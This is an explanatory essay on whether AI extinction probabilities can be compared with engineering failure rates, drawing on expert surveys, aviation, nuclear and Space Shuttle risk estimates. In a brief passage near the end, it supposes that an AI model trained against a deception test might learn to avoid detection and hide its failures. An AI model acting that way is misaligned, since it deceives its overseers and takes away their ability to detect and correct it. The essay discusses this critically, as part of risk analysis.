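# Can the probability of AI extinction be communicated like an engineering failure rate?

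## What is being compared when an extinction probability is set beside a plane crash?

Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) state a probability that it will kill every human being by a given date. People informally call this extinction probability p(doom), although some also use the label for wider disasters that leave survivors. Few people have a feel for what a 10% chance of extinction means, so speakers often ask listeners whether they would board a plane that had a 10% chance of crashing. Aircraft engineers also express the chance of failure as a number, and the question therefore seems to put AI and aviation on the same scale. Whether the two numbers are comparable depends on what each one means and how people arrived at it.

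### The plane and the survey behind it

The plane comparison dates back at least to "The AI Dilemma", a talk given in early 2023 by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which is best known for criticising social media. They told their audience that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. Harris then asked whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who made it had warned of "a 10% chance that everybody goes down". Raskin asked the NBC presenter Lester Holt the same question that March. Holt answered "Leave me at the gate!", according to a transcript posted as *Video Link*.

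The figure came from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a group that collects forecasts about AI. The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%. It asked some participants how likely it was that a human failure to control advanced AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question had no deadline. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 162 people answered it, with a median of 10% and a mean of 20.5%.

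"Half of AI researchers" was therefore half of 162 people, about 4% of those AI Impacts had contacted. AI Impacts had assigned its questions at random so that the survey could include more of them, and the other respondents had not received this one. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, makes this point about the 2023 edition in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. When the group put the same question to 661 people that year, the median was again 10%, so the small sample does not explain the figure, though people who ignored the invitation may have thought differently.

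The wording matters more. Harris and Raskin spoke of humans going extinct and dropped the clause about disempowerment. A future in which AI rules over living people would count under the survey's wording, but it has no obvious counterpart in a plane crash that kills everybody aboard. AI Impacts also asked another random group, of 149 people, how likely AI advances were to cause the same outcome by any route, and the median answer was 5%. That was lower than the median for the narrower question, although a broad event cannot be less likely than a narrower event that it contains. AI Impacts suggested that the difference could be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a specific story more likely because it fits one's picture of how things go. The same gap appeared in 2023 with much larger groups, which makes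 chance a poor explanation. The introduction to AI Impacts' questionnaire asked respondents only for their "current best guesses".

### How the number reached the news

For three years the comparison circulated mostly among people who already followed AI. It reached a wider audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) at Anthropic, backed Coxon and gave an estimate of the risk: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Harford, *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026).

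When the BBC put the figure to Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of neural networks, he called 10% a "not unreasonable" estimate but added, Harford reports, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Hinton was declining to defend 10% as a measurement, but he also refused to treat the risk as zero. *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports that in the same interview he said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, and that the chance is hard to estimate because we have never before had a technology that might soon be cleverer than we are.

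### Four terms

A *frequency* is the share of comparable cases in which something has happened. If a commuter's train has been late on 14 of the last 200 mornings, the frequency of lateness is 7%. Anyone with the same records will get the same answer.

A *subjective probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something. For example, someone who has left for the airport may be 80% sure that they locked the front door. The door is either locked or not, there is no series of similar mornings to count, and a partner with a better memory may reasonably give a different number. Hubinger's 10% is also a subjective probability, as the words "I personally think" indicate.

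To estimate a probability from past cases, someone has to choose a *reference class*, the set of cases similar enough to count. An insurer pricing a policy for a 19-year-old driver could look at all drivers, at teenage drivers, or at teenagers who drive that model of car in that city. Each class gives a different frequency, and the insurer cannot tell from the records alone which is right. AI poses a more basic problem, because no technology has yet driven humanity extinct and it is unclear which past cases would count as similar.

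*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. A single wet day after a 10% forecast proves very little. Checking calibration requires many forecasts and someone alive afterwards to compare them with the outcomes. Harford remarks that the psychologist Philip Tetlock taught forecasters to define an event, set a deadline and wait, but that waiting is an unsatisfactory test when the event is human extinction.

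A subjective probability can rest on a frequency, as when the commuter expects tomorrow's train to be late with a probability of 7%. It can also rest on an argument, an analogy or a feeling. All of these can be written as percentages, so readers can't tell from the figure alone what it is based on.

### The parts of a complete number

Readers can't compare "a 10% risk" with another risk until they know the event, the period, the unit of exposure (per flight, per hour or per year, for example), the conditions and whose judgement it is. The survey question, Hubinger's post and the plane example in the talk differ on all of these.

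| | 2022 survey question | Hubinger's post | The plane in the talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction or equally severe, permanent disempowerment, through failure to control AI | Death of all humans | A crash that kills everyone aboard |
| Period | No deadline | The next decade | The length of one flight |
| Unit of exposure | The whole human future | One decade | One flight |
| Conditions | None stated | None in the sentence with the number | The passenger boards |
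| Whose judgement | At least half of 162 researchers | One researcher | Half of the plane's engineers |

Each part of an estimate can change as people repeat it, including the event it refers to. In an interview described in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems would "take over", and called this a "wild guess". Axios attaches the same range to extinction. Hinton may well give both events the same range, but an AI that takes control need not kill everyone, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell which event is meant. The 25% that Axios reports from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is for an even vaguer event, things going "really, really badly".

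The period is just as easy to misstate. Coxon's post, as quoted in a broadcast on the public television station TPT, concerned what AI could do "by the end of the decade". Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly but a few lines later restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030. The restatement shortens the period by more than half but keeps the same percentage.

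Conditions are harder to spot because speakers often leave them unsaid. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026) reports that Hubinger also wrote that the risk from existing models was "low", and that he was worried about systems that might soon develop and improve themselves. So the 10% concerns machines that do not exist yet, and it must include some guess about whether companies will build them. Holt told NBC's viewers that nearly half of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. This matches a different question in the 2022 survey, on which 48% of respondents answered at least 10% and a quarter answered zero. That question explicitly told respondents to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers will exist at some point. Suppose a respondent answers 10% on that assumption but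 thinks it only 50% likely that such machines will arrive this century. The chance of disaster from them this century is then at most 5%.

凤凰网科技 credited the "more than 10%" to Coxon instead of Hubinger. An engineer's failure rate would still be usable after such a mistake, because other engineers could recover it from the same records. A subjective probability is one person's judgement, and without the right name a reader cannot ask what that person knows or how their earlier forecasts turned out. The engineers in the talk's imaginary plane example also had a closer link to their machine than the survey's respondents had to theirs. AI Impacts chose people who had published papers on machine learning, and nobody has built the system in question.

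### From a decade to a year, and to a flight

Periods and units can be converted, with an assumption. Let *h* be the chance that extinction happens in a given year, provided that it has not happened before. This is the hazard. If *h* is the same every year, the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself ten times. A 10% extinction probability leaves a 90% chance of getting through, so:

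(1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.90, and therefore *h* = 1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

That is about 1.05% a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives nearly the same answer, but the shortcut gets less accurate as the risk grows.

The yearly hazard depends heavily on the period the probability covers. If 10% applied to the time from September 2026 to the end of 2030, as in the most generous reading of Shendruk's paraphrase, the yearly hazard would be about 2.4%, more than double Hubinger's lower bound. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, mentions a 30% chance of extinction within five years as a view that "in some circles" is not extreme. That probability is three times Hubinger's 10%, but the yearly hazard it implies, about 6.9%, is between six and seven times Hubinger's lower bound.

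A constant hazard is a doubtful assumption for a new technology, though it is reasonable for some things, such as a mature component that neither wears in nor wears out. Hubinger himself considers the danger from present systems low, so most of the 10% must lie in later years. A hazard of 0.1% a year for five years and then about 2% a year for another five also adds up to about 10% over the decade, but it has quite different implications for a government deciding what to do this year. The hazard could also fall, if researchers learn to control the systems or governments restrict them. And some of the uncertainty may not build up year by year. A person who says 10% may mean there is one chance in ten that the methods for controlling advanced AI will fail at their first serious test. Spreading that probability evenly over ten years misrepresents it, because the doubt is about a single fact.

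Engineers usually state aircraft failure rates per flight or per flight hour because aircraft repeat the same kind of trip, which lets engineers count failures against trips. If every flight had a 10% chance of crashing, a person who took two flights a year would have about an 88% chance of dying within ten years. Hubinger's 10% covers the whole decade, which at a constant hazard is about a 1 in 35,000 chance per day. To match his number, the plane would have to make a single journey lasting a decade, with all of humanity aboard. Axios uses a closer analogy, in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers there is a one-in-ten chance that the next *generation* of aircraft ends in catastrophe. That risk applies to a whole technology, although "catastrophe" doesn't specify what would happen.

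### Two claims in one comparison

A speaker who compares an extinction probability to a plane crash may be claiming that the estimate is as well grounded in evidence as an engineer's, or that a risk believed to be this large would be unacceptable in aviation or anywhere else.

In much of the public argument in the autumn of 2026, one side attacked the claim about evidence while the other defended the claim about acceptability. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Hinton's figures were "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody who heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing would get on it. Shendruk sides with Huang, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasting it with the odds of dying in a plane crash,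 which draw on more than a century of safety data. Axios describes the same mismatch in how people interpret the number, since 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, while people outside hear a safety alarm.

The claim about evidence needs support from data, models or tested judgement, while the claim about acceptability depends on how much risk people should tolerate, for what benefit, and who gets to decide. A person can hold either claim without the other. A passenger who overhears a mechanic say that the wing will probably hold, nine times out of ten, may walk off the plane without believing that the mechanic has calculated anything. A regulator may ground an airline's fleet because excellent records show that a part fails once in 10,000 flights.

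## Where do engineering failure rates come from, and how accurate have they been?

The plane comparison is persuasive because people believe engineers know how often their machines fail. For airliners they do, because investigators have counted the crashes among hundreds of millions of flights. A new rocket, a bridge or a nuclear reactor may have no failures to count. Engineers then calculate a probability, either from the strength of a structure and the loads on it or from the failure rates of a system's parts. Some of these estimates have been fairly accurate, but the one NASA's managers gave for the Space Shuttle was wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

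### Counting failures

An airline accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of flights. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price makes a crude estimate from about 100,000 commercial flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, which gives roughly one accident per 10 million flights.

Even counting accidents leaves some uncertainty about their rate, because they happen irregularly. If there are three accidents in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is about 0.6 to 8.8 a year. (95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true average.) On Price's figures, that means between one accident per 59 million flights and one per 4 million. Counting over ten years would narrow the range, provided that the aircraft, crews and rules stayed much the same.

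If nothing has failed yet, engineers can still put a ceiling on the rate. Suppose a rocket has flown *n* times without a loss and each flight has the same chance *p* of ending in one. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The ceiling is the value of *p* at which the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and therefore *p* ≈ 3/*n*

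Statisticians use the *rule of three* to estimate a failure rate when nothing has failed yet. After *n* trials without a failure, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost the same as −*p* when the failure rate *p* is small. By this rule, it takes 300 flights without a failure to show that the risk is under 1 in 100. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, so engineers could only use that record to rule out a risk above about 1 in 8.

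One of the best-known numbers in aviation safety is a design target rather than a measured failure rate. American and European regulators ask makers of large airliners to show that each failure condition that could destroy the aircraft will occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. According to the regulators' guidance, airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these. The regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one accident from such faults per 10 million hours. They assumed there were 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided this allowance among them.

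The target therefore applies to a single type of failure, not to the whole plane, and no flight test could confirm it. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without the failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate that many. Manufacturers instead use analysis to show that they have met the target, so "one in a billion" is a requirement rather than aviation's measured failure rate.

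### Strength against load

Structural engineers calculate how likely a bridge is to fail, since nobody builds a thousand copies to count how many fall down. They treat the strength of a part and the load on it as uncertain quantities and find the probability that the load exceeds the strength. Vrouwenvelder (2014) does this with a *limit state function*, a formula that is negative when the structure fails. The simplest one is strength minus load, *R* − *S*.

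Suppose that a factory's steel rods can hold 60 kilonewtons on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical scatter) of 4. The heaviest load in a year averages 41 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 3. If both quantities follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the engineer first works out the *reliability index*, β. This is the average safety margin divided by the scatter of that margin:

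β = (60 − 41) / √(4² + 3²) = 19 / 5 = 3.8

The failure probability is then Φ(−β), the share of a standard bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its centre. For β = 3.8 this is about 7 in 100,000 a year.

Now suppose the factory's quality control slips and the standard deviation of the rods' strength rises from 4 to 6 kilonewtons, while the average strength stays the same. β falls to 19/√45, or about 2.83, and the failure probability rises about thirtyfold, to about 2 in 1,000. An engineer who still assumed a standard deviation of 4 kilonewtons would miss this increase.

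The failure probability also depends on the shape of the curves. Engineers often describe the largest wind or snow load of a year with the Gumbel distribution, which allows for more very high values than the bell curve does. If the load in the first example follows a Gumbel distribution with the same average of 41 and standard deviation of 3, the failure probability becomes about 7 in 10,000, ten times the original answer, even though the engineer entered the same numbers. Tests on a few hundred rods will establish the average and the scatter quite well, but they will provide little information about the one rod in 50,000 that is unusually weak. The failure probability depends on these rare weak rods and on similarly rare high loads.

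Engineers deal with the problem partly by convention. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international body that writes model rules for the field, tells them in *Reliability* to calculate failure probabilities from standardised types of distribution. Engineers who follow the rules can compare their designs even if they don't know the true shape of the load distribution's extreme tail. The required level of safety is also a choice. JCSS's *Target Reliability* treats it as something to optimise, by weighing the cost of more material against the expected loss from a collapse.

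For these reasons reliability engineers call such a probability *notional*, meaning that it follows correctly from the model but does not forecast how many rods will break. According to *Reliability Requirements*, a text on structural design, a calculated risk is a property of the analysis and its assumptions, not of the physical structure. The calculation also leaves out most of what an accident investigator would look for first, such as a design error, a missing bolt or watered-down concrete. *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings* (Proske and Schmid, 2022) points out that modern building standards generally exclude human error.

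Proske and Schmid compared calculations of this kind, taken from 21 publications, with actual collapses. Leaving aside earthquakes and floods, the median calculated failure probability was about 1 in 94,000 a year, while buildings around the world had collapsed at a rate of about 1 in 300,000 a year. The typical calculation was therefore too pessimistic by a factor of about three. For other structures, such as dams and retaining walls, the calculated and observed rates are usually within a factor of two of each other. An earlier study, *Comparison of the collapse frequency and the probability of failure of bridges* (Proske, 2019), also found good agreement, although accidental loads such as floods caused most bridge collapses.

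That is a respectable result for numbers that engineers themselves call notional, but it holds only for the middle of the range. The individual calculations for buildings ran from about 1 in 10 a year to 1 in 10¹⁹. At the second rate, a building should stand, on average, for several hundred million times the present age of the universe. Nobody can know that a building is that safe, because the chance that its inspection certificate was forged is far higher. Some of the agreement in the medians may also come from errors that cancel. Engineers count a failure whenever the load exceeds any one calculated limit, even if the real building would stay up, which makes their figures too high, but they also ignore human error, which makes the figures too low. Proske and Schmid found much higher collapse rates in several developing countries, where people often blame poor training and mistakes. They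 warn that if this explanation is right, the standard safety concept has only limited application there.

### Building a probability from parts

Nuclear meltdowns are too rare for regulators to estimate their frequency by counting them. *Probabilistic risk assessment* instead breaks an accident down into smaller events, many of which are common enough to count. In an event tree, analysts start with a disturbance, such as a power cut, and draw a branch for each safety system working or failing. In a fault tree, they work backwards from the failure of one system to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of two parts failing if both must fail to cause the system failure, and add them, with a small correction for the overlap, if either is enough.

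A plant might lose its outside electricity supply 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years on average. Two diesel generators should then start, but maintenance records show that each fails to start one time in 100. If these failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000, and the plant loses all power 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005 times a year, or once in 200,000 years.

But suppose 5% of each generator's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as contaminated fuel. Both generators then fail together about 6 times in 10,000, and the plant loses all power about once in 34,000 years. The accident is six times as likely, even though each generator is as reliable as before. The operator can estimate the 1 in 100 failure rate from a few years of test starts. The 5% is much harder to establish because double failures are rare, so analysts have to pool records from many plants or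 ask experts.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) examines how far such models can be checked. It was written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which critics had attacked after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Siu and colleagues report that the failure rates for single components in earlier assessments were generally consistent with later operating records. Researchers also compared models of five types of safety system with records and found reasonable agreement for four, with too little data on the fifth. Some early expert estimates of how often disturbances would occur turned out to be too high. But Siu and colleagues concede that accidents are too rare for anyone to validate the models against accident statistics.

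They also deny that a risk assessment predicts anything. It lists the ways an accident could happen and ranks them by likelihood, just as a model of two dice makes seven the most likely total without predicting that the next throw will be a seven. This is fair in that one unlikely accident does not refute a model, but a long enough run of accidents can still count against it.

### The reactor record

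The first full assessment of this kind was the US *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, usually known as WASH-1400. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, quote the study's conclusion that 100 American reactors would therefore have a 1 in 200 chance of one such accident each year.

In 1978 a review group appointed by the NRC and led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but concluded that the analysts had greatly understated their margins of error. The group could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

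Rose and Sweeting counted four core melts in commercial power reactors worldwide up to the end of 2011, over 14,766 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). That is a rate of 1 in 3,700 per reactor-year, with a 95% confidence range from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548. The WASH-1400 figure falls outside this range and looks about five times too low.

However, this conclusion depends on what counts as an accident. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* counts only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, leaving out a smaller accident near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967. That gives three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, or about 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year. Three accidents are compatible with any rate from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 24,000, and this wider range includes the WASH-1400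 figure. Both teams count Fukushima, where three reactors melted down after one tsunami, as a single accident. Counting it as three would raise Rose and Sweeting's rate to about 1 in 2,500.

Siu and colleagues object to all such totals because pooling the world's reactors assumes that they are interchangeable. They argue that the risk depends heavily on how each plant is designed and run, and that operators have made major improvements over the years. This is the reference class problem again. WASH-1400 was about American plants, and by Rose and Sweeting's count the United States had one core melt in 3,731 reactor-years. A single accident is consistent with any rate between about 1 in 670 and 1 in 147,000 per reactor-year, so the American record is too short to show whether the study was right. The worldwide record is long enough to be informative, but many of the reactors in it were unlike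 those studied for WASH-1400.

The causes of the accidents are more informative than the totals. Benjamin and colleagues point out that the control room at Three Mile Island lacked adequate diagnostic equipment, a problem WASH-1400 had not considered. At Chernobyl, the operators took dangerous actions of a kind that no existing analysis covered. Only Fukushima came from a risk that analysts already recognised. Counting it alone gives one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to WASH-1400's estimate. One accident is weak evidence, but it suggests that the study was roughly right about the kinds of accident it considered and that its error came from leaving others out.

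### The Space Shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of the solid-fuel boosters after a freezing night. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry's report, that working engineers at NASA had put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

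NASA's managers had no 300-year launch record to draw on. NASA argued in a 1985 document that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The managers had apparently given a target instead of an estimated rate.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, made a count independently of NASA and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman then adjusted this rate by judgement. Many failures came from the first few flights of new designs, so 1 in 50 seemed fairer for a mature rocket, and very careful selection and inspection of parts might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. The Shuttle also had two boosters, which doubled the risk. So even with the best available count, someone had to decide which earlier rockets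 resembled the new one.

There had also been physical warnings. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, once to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials concluded that the safety factor was three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

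The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011 and lost two crews, the second aboard *Columbia* in 2003. That is 1 loss in about 68 flights, with a 95% range from about 1 in 19 to 1 in 560. The engineers' figure is well within that range. If the managers' figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million.

*Shuttle Risk Progression*, by the NASA analyst Teri Hamlin (2011), used the final risk model and 30 years of experience to estimate the risk throughout the shuttle program. It put the risk for the first flight at 1 in 12, according to Benjamin and colleagues. A news report copied on the space-history site collectSPACE gives slightly higher risks from a NASA hindsight study, 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16. These figures also come from a model. If the chance of a loss really was 1 in 10 on each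 flight, NASA had only about an 8% chance of getting through its first 24 flights without one, so either the agency was lucky or the hindsight figure is somewhat too high.

| Who or what | How they got the number | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, before 1986 | A claim about what crewed flight requires | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, before 1986 | Engineering judgement | About 1 in 100 |
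| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983 | The Wiggins approach with more failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| NASA, 1995 | Risk assessment of part of the system | 1 in 131 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | Similar, without joining the parts together | 1 in 234 |
| NASA, 2003 to 2010 | Full risk assessments, after *Columbia* | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
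| Hindsight estimate for the first flight | Final model, applied backwards | 1 in 12 |
| Actual record | Two losses in 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

The dated estimates in the table come from Benjamin and colleagues. Wiggins and the working engineers both relied on judgement, but their estimates differed by a factor of at least ten, so engineering judgement is little guarantee of accuracy. Three years before *Challenger*, Weatherwax drew more on failure records and came much closer to the eventual rate.

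Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that just before the *Challenger* flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed risk assessment would have shown at the time. They got this figure by rerunning the final model as if neither accident had happened, with one of them guessing how low earlier analysts would have rated the two causes. Engineers already knew that cold could stiffen the seals and that foam from the fuel tank could hit the orbiter, but NASA had grown confident because earlier flights had come back safely.

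Direct counts of failures show the same pattern in other rockets. In Benjamin and colleagues' data on 19 launch systems, 28% of early launches failed, compared with about 7% over the systems' whole histories up to 1999. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely explain that risk assessments have been too optimistic about new vehicles because analysts typically model a mature vehicle, whose worst faults engineers have already found and fixed.

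Some engineers now propose adding a margin to the calculated risk for what they have missed. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) suggest adding nothing for a system with at least 125 flights behind it and a risk that has levelled off. For new technology developed under significant time pressure, in an organisation that ranks cost or schedule at least as high as safety, they would add about four times the calculated risk. Under extreme time pressure, the addition could reach nine times. These multipliers are only rough estimates of how wrong engineers' calculations tend to be, because they come from a handful of programmes, mostly in spaceflight.

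### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general form of this correction. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of the disaster *if the argument is sound*. The argument may rest on a mistaken theory, an oversimplified model or a slip in the arithmetic. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

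P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The reader should therefore put the risk at about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, with almost all of it coming from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

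One chance in a thousand is not a harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists have made such mistakes with lives at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected a reaction involving one form of lithium.

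Ord and colleagues also examined a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, where some people feared that an experiment might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists had used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far higher than the risk it was supposed to measure. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found a gap in the reasoning, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

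The formula would have helped at NASA. Suppose a reader in 1985 thought the managers' argument had a 90% chance of being sound, and expected a loss on one flight in 50 if it was not. The reader's estimate would have been about 1 in 500, which is 200 times the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Almost all of that estimate would have come from the 10% chance that the argument was unsound.

Ord and colleagues note that possible error makes little difference to a probability as large as 10%, perhaps moving it to 10.001%. That is true if the argument is about as reliable as a good scientific paper, but few people would rate an argument about future AI so highly. Suppose someone's reasoning leads to a 10% chance of extinction, and they think the reasoning is only 50% likely to be sound. If they would otherwise put the risk at 1%, their overall estimate should be 5.5%. If they would otherwise put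 it at 20%, it should be 15%. Doubt can therefore move a 10% estimate in either direction, but it can't multiply it by a thousand, as it can with one in a billion. To bring the estimate down to an engineer's one in a million, a critic would have to be almost certain that AI is safe if the pessimists' argument fails.

### How much of this is frequency?

Only some engineering failure estimates are "frequentist", meaning based on how often something has happened, though people sometimes contrast extinction estimates with engineering ones on that basis. Airline crash rates and diesel generator failure rates are frequentist. A reliability index is not if the tail of its probability distribution is assumed. WASH-1400 is only partly frequentist, because it combined counts of component failures with judgements about structures and human behaviour.

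Siu and colleagues explain that the range around a calculated core damage frequency expresses the assessor's own uncertainty. The frequency is a rate of events per year, and the analysts' belief about it is a subjective probability. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, estimated the core melt frequency from operating experience, including near misses. They then used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to add the WASH-1400 result as if it were one expert's opinion.

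Price concludes that the *Challenger* engineers' probabilities and those for AI differ only in degree. He argues that no large statistical trials supported the Shuttle figures, and that risk managers often have to extract their probabilities from experts' qualitative assessments. He is right that there is no sharp division, but the difference in degree is very large. Ullian had 2,900 rocket flights to count. The engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had seals from earlier flights that they could examine and measure. Nobody has a comparable set of cases in which machines drove the species that built them extinct.

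Engineers can also test a machine in pieces. Feynman describes how makers of aircraft engines normally study the materials first, then the bearings and other parts, then the complete engine, so that they find most faults while these are still cheap to fix. NASA had designed the Shuttle's main engine all at once, and he blamed this for many of its troubles. Even so, he could estimate the engine's failure rate from its record of about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time and 3 in the second. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission used about 500 seconds, he arrived at 1 in 500 per engine per mission. That figure is partly a guess, but engineers could check it by running the engine for longer on a test stand.

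Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a launch vehicle typically halves over about its first 40 flights, because engineers fix each fault after it appears. But Hamlin found that the Shuttle's safety improved little during its first 25 flights, and large improvements came only after the accidents had exposed the main causes of risk. Engineers couldn't learn this way from an accident that killed everybody, because no one would be left to make the next design safer.

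AI developers do have some evidence of this sort, since they test their models before release and can study smaller failures afterwards. But a nuclear engineer can trace how two failed generators lead to a melted core, and AI developers have no comparable established chain of causes from those smaller failures to the death of all humans. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer writes that safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models, while AI companies have benchmarks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, published the engineer's review as *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*.

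The same engineer distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre or an emergency valve that has rusted open. Training an AI model to pass a test for deception may make it honest, or it may teach the model to avoid detection, which a cracked turbine blade cannot learn to do. In the second case, an evident failure has become a hidden one, and the record of near misses would improve while the danger stayed the same or grew.

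## Is a probability for an unprecedented event the same kind of number?

The engineers who assessed reactors and rockets relied partly on judgement, but they nearly always had something to count, whereas AI extinction has never happened. Whether a percentage for an unprecedented event means anything depends on what a probability is, which people have debated for more than 200 years.

### Probability as a share of cases

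On the strictest view, a probability is a frequency. The Victorian logician John Venn, writing about the share of boys and girls among births, held that "probability is nothing but that proportion". The philosopher Alan Hájek quotes him in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* and explains the view's problems. On this view, if a fair coin is tossed once and lands heads, its probability of heads is 100%, and a coin that nobody has tossed has no probability of heads at all. AI will either cause human extinction by 2036 or it won't, so the probability can only be 0% or 100% on this view, and Hubinger's 10% is wrong either way.

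Some frequentists say instead that a probability is the share of trials in which the event *would* happen if the trials went on forever. This is hard to make sense of even for a coin, which would have to survive infinitely many tosses without wearing out. For AI, someone would have to imagine the years from 2026 to 2036 repeating endlessly and decide what may change between runs, because if nothing changed, every run would end the same way.

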